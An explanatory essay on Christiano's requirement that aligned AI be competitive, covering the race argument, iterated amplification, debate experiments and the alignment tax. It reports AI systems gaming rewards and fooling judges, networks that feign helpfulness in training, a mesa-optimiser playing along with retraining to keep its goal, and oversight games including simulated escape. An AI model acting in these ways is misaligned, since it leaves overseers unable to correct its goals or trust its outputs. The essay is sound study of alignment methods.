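# Paul Christiano's requirement that aligned AI compete with unaligned AI

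## Why Christiano asked alignment to be competitive, and what he meant by it

Competitiveness is a standard for judging methods of alignment, meaning methods for getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. A competitive method yields systems about as capable, and about as cheap to build and run, as the ones developers could make if they ignored alignment. Paul Christiano has held alignment research to this standard since 2016, because he thinks people will come under pressure to use an unaligned system if they must give up much power or money for an aligned one. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He had finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at the AI company OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team aligning language models.

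Christiano uses "alignment" in a narrow sense, often called intent alignment, in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. If an AI assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned, because it has the right motive and is only misinformed. This makes the competitiveness requirement more modest than it first sounds. An aligned system may make as many mistakes as an unaligned one, as long as developers can give it the right motive without sacrificing much.

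Wei Dai, who has often debated Christiano's proposals, objected that the narrow definition draws attention away from the urgent problems it leaves out, such as defending people's values against manipulation by other AIs. Christiano agreed that a definition should not settle which problems take priority, and kept the narrow sense so that people could discuss the problems separately. A method could therefore be fully competitive in his sense and do nothing to solve the problems that worried Dai.

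### The race argument of 2016

Christiano made his case in a November 2016 essay about what he called prosaic AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the range of things people can do. Prosaic AGI would come from scaling up existing techniques, with no new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of it at more than 10 per cent, which looks low now that the leading developers routinely scale up known techniques.

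He expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning. The program acts, a formula scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Profit is a convenient reward because a computer can calculate it. Other goals are much harder to write down. Christiano's *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017) gives the examples of maintaining law and order and helping people to understand their own values, where a sophisticated system can score well on any simple stand-in for the goal without achieving it.

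Christiano considered a decentralised autonomous organisation, roughly a company that software runs without managers, trained to maximise its profit. He thought such organisations probably do people good while they are weak, because the law can govern them and shareholders can collect the earnings as long as the shareholders control the computers and the reward signal. A much stronger one might make cheaper widgets than any human firm, but it might also influence government policy, extort and manipulate. At some point these organisations become too powerful for their owners or the police to control, and nobody has a ready way to make them represent the shareholders' interests instead of maximising the measure of profit they were trained on.

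The owners can respond cautiously by refusing to let the system act on its own, or by handicapping it until they are sure they can control it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Christiano illustrated the drawback of such caution with an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. The owner can approve the design and see what happens, or reject whatever is beyond human understanding and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do.

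Even if everybody agrees to be cautious in this way, anyone can gain an economic advantage by skimping on the agreement, and some people would prefer a world that such systems dominate. If the systems are powerful enough, a few defectors may quickly overtake the honest majority. Christiano compared the situation to nuclear weapons.

Laid out in steps, the argument has six premises, five of them empirical.

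1. Developers can build very powerful systems by scaling known techniques, and can train them towards goals that are easy to measure. (Empirical: a forecast about technology.)
2. When those systems arrive, nobody will know how to make them pursue their owners' real wishes at full strength. (Empirical, and research could make it false.)
3. A handicapped system achieves a good deal less than an unrestricted one. (Empirical. The size of the gap is unknown.)
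4. Some people will run the unrestricted system anyway. (Empirical: a claim about behaviour and about how well institutions can restrain it.)
5. Those people can pull ahead before anyone stops them. (Empirical, and it depends heavily on the speed of progress.)
6. A significant risk of permanently spoiling humanity's future justifies a large effort to avoid it. (A value judgement.)

If all six hold, making AI safe by handicapping it depends on nearly everyone keeping to an agreement, and researchers have good reason to look for a way to align AI without handicapping it.

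A commenter on the republished essay challenged the claim that nobody knows how to align such systems at full strength. The commenter argued that reward shapes how a system thinks without necessarily becoming its goal, so well-chosen rewards might produce a system that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that a system that earns high reward in training need not be trying to earn it. But he did not think anyone knew how to choose rewards that would have the desired effect, and he invited people to propose some. He also did not expect the arrival of prosaic AGI to help much. He thought that having the finished system to experiment on might let researchers work several times faster, but would not give them the idea they lacked.

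The premise that defectors can pull ahead seems to me the weakest of the six, and Christiano presented it as a possibility. He thought the world could probably handle the situation, but with "a significant risk of trouble". The risk would be larger if progress were surprisingly fast, if politics were tense, or if many separate groups were developing AI. Much also depends on how large a lead the first developers have. Some people expect the first group with very powerful AI to be so far ahead that it can take its time and be selective about how it uses the technology. A careful leader in that position could use an alignment method that made its AI less competitive. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he found such a lead conceivable but unlikely. He expected the first developers to enter a world already full of AI almost as good as theirs, which would leave them little time to be careful.

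He was less consistent about how much of the problem comes from competition. In the same interview he said that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". If everyone's property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could opt out and develop AI slowly on their own land. But whoever advances faster now gets a larger share of the world's resources, even without a war, so anyone who goes slowly loses out. Yet he went on to say that without any competition the problem might still be a third as large, because most people want nicer things next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical. The second statement is more careful, and it strengthens the case for alignment methods that add little expense or delay, because an impatient developer will skip a burdensome precaution even without rivals, but has no reason to skip one that adds no burden.

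Christiano saw two possible solutions. People could agree to forgo the most effective systems, or researchers could remove the trade-off between effectiveness and alignment. He emphasised technical work even though he thought people's behaviour would affect the outcome more than research done in advance. Research was much easier to influence. He said that increasing it by 10 per cent would be very cheap, while an equally large change in how people behave would be an epic undertaking.

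### What the standard demands

Christiano's worry predates the 2016 essay. Taylor and colleagues (2016) credit a 2015 piece of his with the point that, if alignment techniques cannot scale with intelligence, large gaps will open between what machine learning can do safely and what it can do efficiently. He turned this worry into a definition in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (February 2017).

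Christiano began by noting that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI, for example by settling for a spreadsheet. The important question is how much people must give up for safety. Ideally, they would give up nothing, and the aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. In practice, this means that alignment requires no extra engineering for each new domain and not much more data or computing. It also means that the method does not force developers to use particular techniques or otherwise restrict their choices.

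By a more exact test, Christiano would count a method as a success if its additional costs are sublinear, meaning that the fraction of resources going to alignment research and extra running costs falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. If U is the cost of the unaligned system, used as a rough measure of its power, and A(U) is the cost that alignment adds, the test is that A(U)/U tends to zero as U grows.

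Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment adds 10√U, and compare this with a method that always adds a tenth of U.

| Cost of the unaligned system, U | Added cost, 10√U | As a share of U | Added cost at a constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10,000,000 |

The square-root method passes because its overhead, though still rising in absolute terms, shrinks as a share of U by a factor of ten each time U grows a hundredfold. The constant 10 per cent overhead fails at any scale, though people might well accept it.

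The test measures how the overhead grows, not whether it is small at any particular moment. A constant overhead of 0.1 per cent would fail too, although at U = 100 million it exactly equals the overhead of the square-root method. A method that added 1,000,000√U would pass, but at the same U it would multiply the total cost by about a hundred, and no company in a race would use it. Christiano must therefore have wanted more than the limit, and his looser wording, that a competitive method should impose "minimal overhead, performance penalties, or restrictions", has to cover the size of the overhead.

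Whether alignment is a one-time or a recurring cost also matters. If researchers can solve the problem once, for 1,000, that adds 10 per cent to the cost of a 10,000 system but only 0.001 per cent to the cost of a 100 million one. If they have to solve it again for every domain or every improvement in the underlying techniques, the cost of alignment may grow as fast as the systems do.

Christiano paired competitiveness with two other requirements, security and scalability. A method is secure if it works acceptably even when an adversary influences the environment. It is scalable if it keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Christiano noted that a method that fails to scale needs continual investment to keep up, and so may also stop being competitive.

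Christiano said that the three requirements together ruled out most of the research programmes he knew of. One approach to reliability trains many models and acts only when they agree. Ten full-sized models cost about ten times as much to run as one, however large the models become, so running all of them does not meet the requirements. Christiano thought the approach could stay competitive only if developers found a way to represent the whole group implicitly, without running every member. In learning from human feedback, people judge a system's behaviour and training favours what they prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so the method would have to learn from relatively few of them, and Christiano counted it among the approaches that might scale but were not yet competitive. In his own proposal, iterated amplification, a person works with copies of an AI to train a more capable one.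 An open question was whether the gain from working in a group would outweigh the overhead of coordinating it.

### Why so strict a standard

Christiano gave two reasons for the requirement in 2017. The first is that it keeps research honest. It is easy to see whether a method is plausibly competitive, but if it isn't, it is very hard to tell how far it will fall short. Suppose a proposal is safe only if developers avoid some technique X. This is clearly a restriction, but nobody can say how much it will handicap developers, because X could turn out to be anything from unimportant to essential. Christiano thought that people who predict the handicap will probably be bearable tend to be too optimistic. A related consideration is that a method that works with every technique researchers can foresee is more likely to work with the ones they can't.

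Rohin Shah, who later became head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has described a practical version of this difficulty. A developer has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints. He told Wiblin that a change meant to improve safety has unanticipated effects on the other constraints. His account describes today's engineering and does not prove anything about future systems. Still, if people inside a leading company cannot predict the side effects of one change to a model they are building now, a confident estimate of how much some restriction will hold back an AI system in ten years deserves little trust.

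The second reason is the race argument again. Anyone who adopts an uncompetitive method alone will fall behind, and by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could require developers to invest in alignment or restrict the kinds of AI they deploy. Christiano thought such rules would be very difficult to enforce within one country and even harder to enforce between countries, since a state that slowed its own AI industry would risk losing to a less prudent one.

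Christiano wrote that society "will be able and willing to pay some efficiency cost" to align AI reliably. But coordinating to accept that loss of efficiency becomes harder as the loss grows, so researchers should make coordination as easy as they can.

This concession matters for how strong the requirement is. The race argument supports reducing the overhead of alignment, since an overhead of 10 per cent is easier to agree on than one of 50, and 1 per cent is easier still. But it gives no particular reason to require an overhead that falls to zero. The strict test has to rest on the first reason, that researchers are likely to make mistakes when they estimate the overhead in advance. One can accept that reason and still believe the world would get by with much less than the test demands.

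### Shah's objection

Shah raised a doubt of this kind in January 2019, in response to the republished *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He thought the three requirements were very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. As Shah understood it, Christiano planned to aim for something known to be sufficient and relax the requirements only if he found a fundamental obstacle. Shah worried that even if the requirements were impossible to meet, this might be very hard to discover. Researchers could then spend years on a problem with no solution, and most of their work would be useless.

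His example, about security, was a world in which no one can ever build a system whose robustness they can establish in advance, but the systems people train are robust enough in practice never to fail catastrophically. Researchers there would keep looking for a guarantee without ever finding one or learning that it is unattainable. Researchers could likewise keep looking for a method whose overhead shrinks to nothing, when a constant overhead of 10 per cent would have been enough to be competitive.

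The strength of this argument depends partly on how dangerous AI would be without further work on alignment. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, guessed that there was about a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people, even without additional work by those most concerned about the long-term future. He called the number extremely rough, and gave it before taking other researchers' opinions into account. Christiano had expressed a similar view in 2016, when he remarked that the world could probably handle the situation. A one-in-ten chance of extinction would be ample reason to work on the problem, but a weaker reason to reject any solution that makes AI much less competitive.

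Christiano had already given an answer in the post, where he expected some readers to find his demands excessive. He saw no fundamental obstruction to meeting them, and until one appeared, he thought there was a significant chance that the problem was solvable, either as stated or with slightly weaker goals. If an obstruction does exist, understanding it in detail would improve later research and help people build the institutions needed to live with imperfect alignment. In the 2016 essay he had been more explicit about the political side, writing that AI researchers would probably need strong evidence that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned before they seriously considered a different approach or began to discuss the coordination needed to cope.

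That is a good answer if the search ends in a clear explanation of why it failed. Shah worried that the search might not end, and another of Christiano's arguments supports that objection. In 2016, responding to people who thought prosaic AGI impossible to align, Christiano wrote that claims of the form "problem X can't be solved" are very hard to establish because they have to cover every possible way someone might solve X. If so, researchers should not count on their failures leading to a proof of impossibility. They may still learn something useful about why particular methods fail, but that would hardly persuade a government to restrain its AI industry.

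Shah was also unsure of his objection. He traced it to his pessimism about conceptual thinking, which seemed to him the main way anyone could discover a fundamental obstruction. He said that phrasing it this way made him less confident in the objection, since conceptual thinking had occasionally been very important. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about when to accept a weaker goal. Christiano's allowance for slightly weaker goals would probably admit a method with a small constant overhead, but he did not say how long researchers should look for something better before accepting it.

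## Testing iterated amplification against an unaligned benchmark

Iterated amplification, Christiano's own attempt at a competitive method, trains a model to match a team made up of a person and several copies of the model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and breaks it into subquestions.
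2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model until it gives the team's answer by itself in one step. This is distillation.
5. The person starts again with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so it can only learn what the person can answer alone. Once it has learned the easy answers, the person can work with copies of it to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those next. Someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system might ask the copies to estimate construction costs and find groups of passengers whom each design would serve badly. The person then weighs the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts. Christiano hoped the model would learn those values along with the skill, without a reward formula that it could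 satisfy in the wrong way.

Distillation keeps the scheme's computation manageable. Suppose every question splits into ten subquestions, for six levels. Working through the full tree means answering a million questions at the bottom level. With distillation, the team splits each question only once per round and calls the model about ten times. After six rounds the model can, ideally, match the full tree with a single call. In practice some accuracy is lost, because the model is always a little worse than the team it imitates, and the team needs several correct subanswers at once.

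Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where an item would end up after many shuffles. A hand-written program played the person. To follow an item through twelve shuffles, it asked where six would take the item, and then where six more would take it from there. For comparison, the researchers trained a model directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. The extra computation went into producing the training answers, each of which took three to ten calls to the model and to a second model that imitated the person. But amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

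Doubling the computing would fail Christiano's strict test, under which overhead must shrink towards zero as a share of the total. It might be tolerable if developers used amplification only in a late stage of training. If that stage took 5 per cent of the computing, doubling it would add 5 per cent to the total. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged a larger uncertainty. A hand-written program split the questions in their experiments, so they did not test whether people can split up messy real ones.

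### The design that amplification has to beat

The requirement that aligned AI be competitive means little until someone specifies the competitor. In March 2018, Christiano described a possibly unsafe AI design that he kept in mind as an unaligned benchmark.

The benchmark has three parts, which developers train in parallel. A world model predicts what the AI will observe if it takes a given series of actions. A reward model learns from the scores people give to series of actions and the predicted observations. The third part consists of a policy that proposes actions and a value function that estimates how well things will go from a given point.

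Developers improve the policy and value function roughly as DeepMind did in AlphaZero, its program for chess, Go and shogi. A tree search explores many possible continuations, using the policy to choose which to look at and the value function to judge where they lead. The policy is then trained to predict the action the search selected, so the next search starts from a better policy. This resembles amplification and distillation, with the search doing what the team does in amplification. But the rules of the game determine whether AlphaZero won, and amplification has no such outside score.

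Christiano thought that with very powerful networks such a system could plausibly "decisively outcompete humans". He expected it to fail in two ways.

One failure comes from the objective. Once the AI's plans become too complicated to follow, people can score them only by their predicted results, so the AI searches for plans whose results look good. Rewarding the AI for keeping people in control would not help much, since people can often tell only whether they seem to be in control. Judging directly whether a future is good is no easier, because it means evaluating a whole world under unfamiliar conditions. In either case, a powerful search will exploit any difference between how things look and how they are, for instance by controlling the sensor readings.

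The other failure can occur even if the reward is right. Many networks would score well in training, and Christiano thought a good number of them would have somewhat wrong goals. Evolution, similarly, selected humans for reproduction, but humans want many other things. A network with wrong goals may still behave well in training because it has learned that appearing helpful is rewarded. When conditions change, many copies could start pursuing the wrong goals at the same time, and people might have no way to recover.

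### Three changes and three conditions

Christiano's aligned version keeps the overall design of the benchmark and makes three changes. Assistants trained by iterated amplification help people score plans, so a person can ask what a baffling action is for. These assistants also replace the world model and the value function, predicting what actions will lead to and how good the results will be. Finally, developers train and check the system for its worst behaviour as well as its average behaviour. They can search for inputs that make it misbehave and train on them, try to prove limits on what it will do, or inspect its internal workings.

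He thought the result had a chance of being nearly as good as the benchmark, on three conditions.

The assistants must predict as well as the networks they replace. Christiano could argue that amplification can work even if the team is inefficient, because if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model can still learn from them. But a model can improve in every round without catching up with a directly trained one. If the first round improves it by 10 per cent and each later round by half as much as the one before, it will never get more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start. Amplification would appear to fail this condition if, on a set of questions with known answers, a directly trained model kept its lead however many rounds the other went through. Such questions would most likely test skills that depend on intuition gained from millions of examples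 and that nobody knows how to break into steps.

Training for the worst case must also leave average performance intact. It would fail this requirement if the trade-off persisted as models grew, for example if the safer model always needed to be twice the size to do the same work. One commenter on Christiano's proposals found it implausible that a distillation step safe enough to trust could keep up with developers who put no safety restrictions on their models or search methods. Wei Dai answered by quoting Christiano's view that the known techniques all felt very difficult but had not yet met "convincing deal-breakers", which is a reason to keep trying but not a prediction that they will succeed.

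The last condition is that neither change adds much overhead to training. The doubling in the toy experiments is weak evidence against this, because nobody had tried hard to reduce the overhead. Overhead that grew as the questions got harder would be stronger evidence. This could happen if people needed more and more subquestions to stay ahead of the model.

### Kokotajlo's dilemma

All three conditions assume that developers can fit the safe method into the training that makes an AI powerful. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, questioned this in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a December 2019 post. He conjectured that the most advanced AI would come from training the best algorithms on the best objectives in the best environments, and that a system missing any of these would be much less capable. Suppose the best route to general intelligence were training on a large and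 varied collection of video games. Someone who wanted an AI that wins honest debates in front of human judges would have two options.

Developers could train the AI on debates from the start, but it would then miss the games that make its rivals intelligent and would probably be uncompetitive. Or they could train it on the games first and then retrain it to debate. By then it might be a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that pursues a goal of its own. If it understood what was happening, it could play along with the retraining to keep that goal. Kokotajlo concluded that competitive safety schemes would have to involve deliberately creating misaligned systems and then working out how to align them.

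He also distinguished between competing on cost and competing on arrival time, because a safe system might match its unsafe rivals on one and fall far behind on the other. He worried more about lateness. Christiano's formal test covers only cost, so a method could pass it with almost no overhead and still arrive too late.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that amplification and debate rest on a seldom-stated assumption that language modelling alone will provide enough capability. He thought it probably would, arguing that language might contain enough structure to teach all the high-level thinking needed, especially if the first very advanced system's main job is to help build the next one. Christiano doubted that predicting text would be enough to compete, and did not think his approach depended on it.

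He proposed a middle option between Kokotajlo's two. Developers could train an agent and a question-answerer together, with each training step improving both, so that whatever the agent learns is always available to the question-answerer. A question-answerer added afterwards would work less well, because it would miss regularities the agent had learned from its main task and so be less intelligent than the agent it was meant to explain. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, would have played nearly as well if it had been learning to answer questions at the same time. Christiano thought it probably would, if a slightly larger network could do both jobs and training could find that network in only slightly more time. He called the first condition a key premise for the whole project.

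Kokotajlo softened his claim after John Maxwell, another commenter, pointed out that he had moved from saying developers *must* create misaligned agents to listing ways in which they *might*. He conceded that the dilemma would not arise if learning to predict text reliably produced systems without goals of their own. In a later update he wrote that this seemed true enough in practice and that he should have doubted it less.

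Developers in effect took his second option, training first and aligning afterwards, as much for commercial reasons as for safety. Careless developers retrain their models too, so retraining puts careful ones at much less of a competitive disadvantage. The danger now lies in the retraining itself. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recalled that in early 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from scaling up pretrained models alone at 5 to 10 per cent, and the chance that reinforcement learning on top of them would inadvertently favour misaligned personas at 10 to 15 per cent. He listed long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards results in the world, as a further danger.

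### How the test has changed

Frontier developers today train one large model to predict text, then apply large-scale reinforcement learning to what it writes. The model plans mostly by reasoning in words, without the separate world model and tree search of the 2018 benchmark. When a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much programming, developers base the reward on that check. Otherwise, they rely on human ratings or another AI acting as judge.

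Pretraining narrows Christiano's test. Careful and careless developers can now start from the same kind of pretrained model, so amplification no longer has to supply all the knowledge that the benchmark gets from direct training. The aligned method still has to produce rewards that can be used to train a model as capable as its unaligned competitors, at a similar cost.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has documented a frontier company using such oversight methods in production. This is only weak evidence that the methods are uncompetitive, because companies do not publish everything they do.

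*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tests a method that resembles amplification and distillation. Several copies of a model discuss a question, and the model then learns to prefer the answer that most of them settle on. The method improved performance consistently and took 0.73 to 1.68 hours of GPU time. Training on a majority vote without discussion took 0.075 to 0.58 hours, with results ranging from a loss of 0.6 per cent to a gain of 13.6 per cent. The paper calls the two times comparable, though the method with discussion took roughly ten times as long at the low ends of the ranges and three times as long at the high ends. A third method, using reinforcement learning, took longer than either and sometimes seriously harmed performance. The discussion therefore seems worth the extra computation, but no person takes part in it, and a majority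 of copies can agree on something false or unwanted.

### Debate as a source of reward

Most recent work has tested debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Like amplification, debate relies on the AI's own abilities to help the overseer, but a debater can win by concealing a flaw.

The most direct comparison is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that included Rohin Shah. The team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether it was right. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution first. The model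 that wrote the solutions also played the critic, and in that role its reward was higher the more often the judge rejected the solution. The team also trained a model on the correct answers to estimate the best result they could hope for.

At its peak, the debate-trained model solved 74.7 per cent of new problems, compared with 72.6 per cent for the ordinary judge and 77.3 per cent for training on correct answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods. The debate-trained model also maintained its peak performance, while the model trained with the ordinary judge got worse as it learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of that model's solutions impersonated the judge or the critic. Without correct answers to check against, a developer would not know when to stop training.

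Whether this counts as competitive depends on the rival. If a computer can check the answers, a developer indifferent to alignment would train on those checks and score 2.6 points higher. If no such check exists, the developer would have to rely on a judge, and debate might produce the better model. Christiano would then have less reason to worry about the race, since even a careless company would want to use debate. But the experiment only simulated such problems by hiding the correct answers to mathematics problems, and a judge may find it much harder to spot the flaw in a persuasive argument about policy than in one about algebra.

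Debate also took longer to train. Only half of each batch of examples improved the solver, and the team cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable. Critics without a word limit soon learned to win by writing at length, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. This limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic still learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections.

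A shorter debate might be enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without training them. They scored how well each pair's weaker model judged answers, giving equal weight to correct and incorrect ones. Compared with letting an answer's author argue for it unopposed, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit. If this also holds in training, developers could drop the later rounds and save much of the computation. However, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped when they deliberately weakened the judge, and weak judges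 are the case that matters most for supervising very capable AI.

### Supervising successive generations

Iterated amplification has to work many times, with each model helping to train a slightly better one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well supervision works as the gap in ability between supervisor and supervised grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side supervises and the other tries to evade that supervision. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven.

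When the supervised model was 400 points stronger in general ability, supervision succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape by an AI. All four rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate did best because judges improved with general ability while debaters became no better at misleading them. But the debaters in this game always argued against each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

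Dividing the gap into smaller steps can help, but every step has to succeed. Ten independent steps that each worked 95 per cent of the time would all work only about 60 per cent of the time. A scheme could therefore add little overhead in each round and still be too unreliable to replace the benchmark.

### What theory adds about cost

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proving a competitiveness result. It addresses a weakness in methods that split questions into parts. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. Suppose the debater claims that a large number is prime. A quick test may show that it is not, but the debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and deny that any range contains a factor. Its opponent knows one of the denials is false but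 cannot say which without factoring the number, which may be infeasible.

In their protocol, one AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither AI can locate the flaw in the argument, the prover cannot reliably show that any estimate is wrong, and loses on average.

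The theorem sets an upper limit on how much computing an honest estimator needs compared with the prover. If each claim splits into q subclaims, the limit includes a factor of q × 2^(3q). This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten, the number in the tree described earlier. The estimator may need far less computing than this, but the guarantee is useful only when claims split into a few parts.

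The protocol can also reject a true answer if the honest prover cannot find a stable argument for it, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, a claim that most studies support a drug is fairly stable if two-thirds of them do, because a few flawed studies could not reverse it. Rejecting answers without stable arguments is sensible for safety, but it reduces performance somewhat, since an unaligned rival would give the answer anyway. The current version of the theorem, from July 2026, corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.

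Training may also fail to find a winning strategy for the honest side, even if one exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who must learn from the judge's verdicts what convinces it. The paper constructs problems that debaters can never learn when they oppose each other, but could learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated.

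They also showed that a judge's errors can multiply the learner's. For any number d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes when the judge is always right, but a number proportional to d × k when the judge is wrong k times. If d is 20 and the judge errs once in a hundred rounds, the learner could be wrong in roughly one round in five. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker AI models do so. A developer who needs human judges to keep errors rare will have to include the cost of their verdicts in the overhead.

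## The alignment tax: paying it or reducing it

Amplification and debate require extra model calls, slower training and human verdicts. These are all part of what Christiano calls the alignment tax, which is whatever a developer gives up in money, computing, performance or time by insisting that an AI be aligned. He explained the idea in a 2019 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference, *Current work in AI alignment*, and credited it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* gives "safety tax" as another name for it. Yudkowsky's 2017 page *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which the entry lists as related reading, treats the tax as a delay.

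The alignment tax may be large or small. If it is zero, nobody has a reason to prefer an unaligned system. If nobody can align a powerful AI at all, a cautious person has to do without one. Christiano's 2017 criterion sets a requirement for how the tax shrinks as systems grow, so a method with a modest tax can still fail it.

### Where amplification sits in Christiano's diagram

Christiano's diagram divides the task of making AI go well into making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its effects on the world. The tax appears only under alignment, although the other two parts will presumably take resources too. Developers and governments can respond by paying the tax or reducing it.

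Paying the alignment tax means accepting a slower or more expensive product. A company may care enough to do this, policymakers may require everyone to do it, or rivals may agree to do it together. Alternatively, researchers can reduce the tax.

The two responses support each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment would reduce a system's performance by 50 per cent, that a company acting alone would accept a loss of at most 5 per cent, and that companies bound by an enforceable agreement would each accept at most 20 per cent. The agreement is useless while the tax is 50 per cent. If research reduces the tax to 15 per cent, the agreement is enough, though no company would accept that loss alone.

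Christiano divided the work of reducing the tax into two approaches. Researchers can advance algorithms that are already easy to align, perhaps ones whose beliefs and decisions people can read, until they perform as well as competing algorithms. Or they can take the algorithms that developers already use and find versions that can be aligned. The first approach requires a small group of researchers to match techniques that a whole industry is funding. The second starts from those techniques, but researchers have to make them safe even though nobody designed them to be.

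Amplification belongs to the second approach. To reach it in the diagram, one makes four more choices:

1. Of the kinds of algorithm that might need aligning, which include planning and deduction, Christiano mostly worked on learning.
2. Within learning, he separated outer alignment, which means training towards the right objective, from inner alignment, which means making sure the trained system robustly pursues that objective. Amplification addresses outer alignment.
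3. Outer alignment is easier when a teacher can demonstrate or judge the behaviour wanted. Amplification is for the harder case, in which the AI has to do better than any available teacher.
4. In that case, researchers can hope that what the AI learned from a teacher extends to new situations, try to infer what the teacher really values, or build a better teacher. Amplification and debate are both ways to build a better teacher.

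Even if amplification added no overhead, the alignment tax would not fall to zero, because developers would still need to achieve inner alignment. That requires the worst-case training and checking that Christiano added to his unaligned benchmark.

### The tax as a drop in test scores

Machine-learning researchers soon used the phrase more narrowly, to mean the performance a language model loses on standard tests when developers tune it to be helpful and harmless. This loss is easy to measure by running the same tests before and after tuning.

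In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic put sample conversations with a polite, honest assistant in front of every request, a very light form of tuning. This hurt small models on some tests but did not hurt the performance of large ones.

The next year, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had tuned by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on people's rankings of answers. The tuned model got worse at several tasks, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed much of the loss, but not all of it. The paper also reported how much computing the tuning took, which is closer to the kind of tax Christiano had in mind. Tuning the largest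 model with reinforcement learning took 60 units of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train the underlying GPT-3. That figure leaves out the wages of about 40 contractors.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic then found that both the size and direction of the effect depended on how large the model was. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they tuned models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models performed considerably worse after tuning. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests that included no worked examples, and did about as well as before on tests that did. This is some evidence that the tax shrinks with scale, but it comes from one family of models and one kind of tuning.

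The loss reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Training on examples of reasoning through to a safe answer cut the share of harmful responses from about 60 to 31 per cent and lowered average accuracy on mathematics and science problems by about 7 per cent. Training on examples of refusal after very little reasoning almost eliminated harmful responses but lowered accuracy by about 31 per cent, probably because the model learned to reason less on all kinds of questions.

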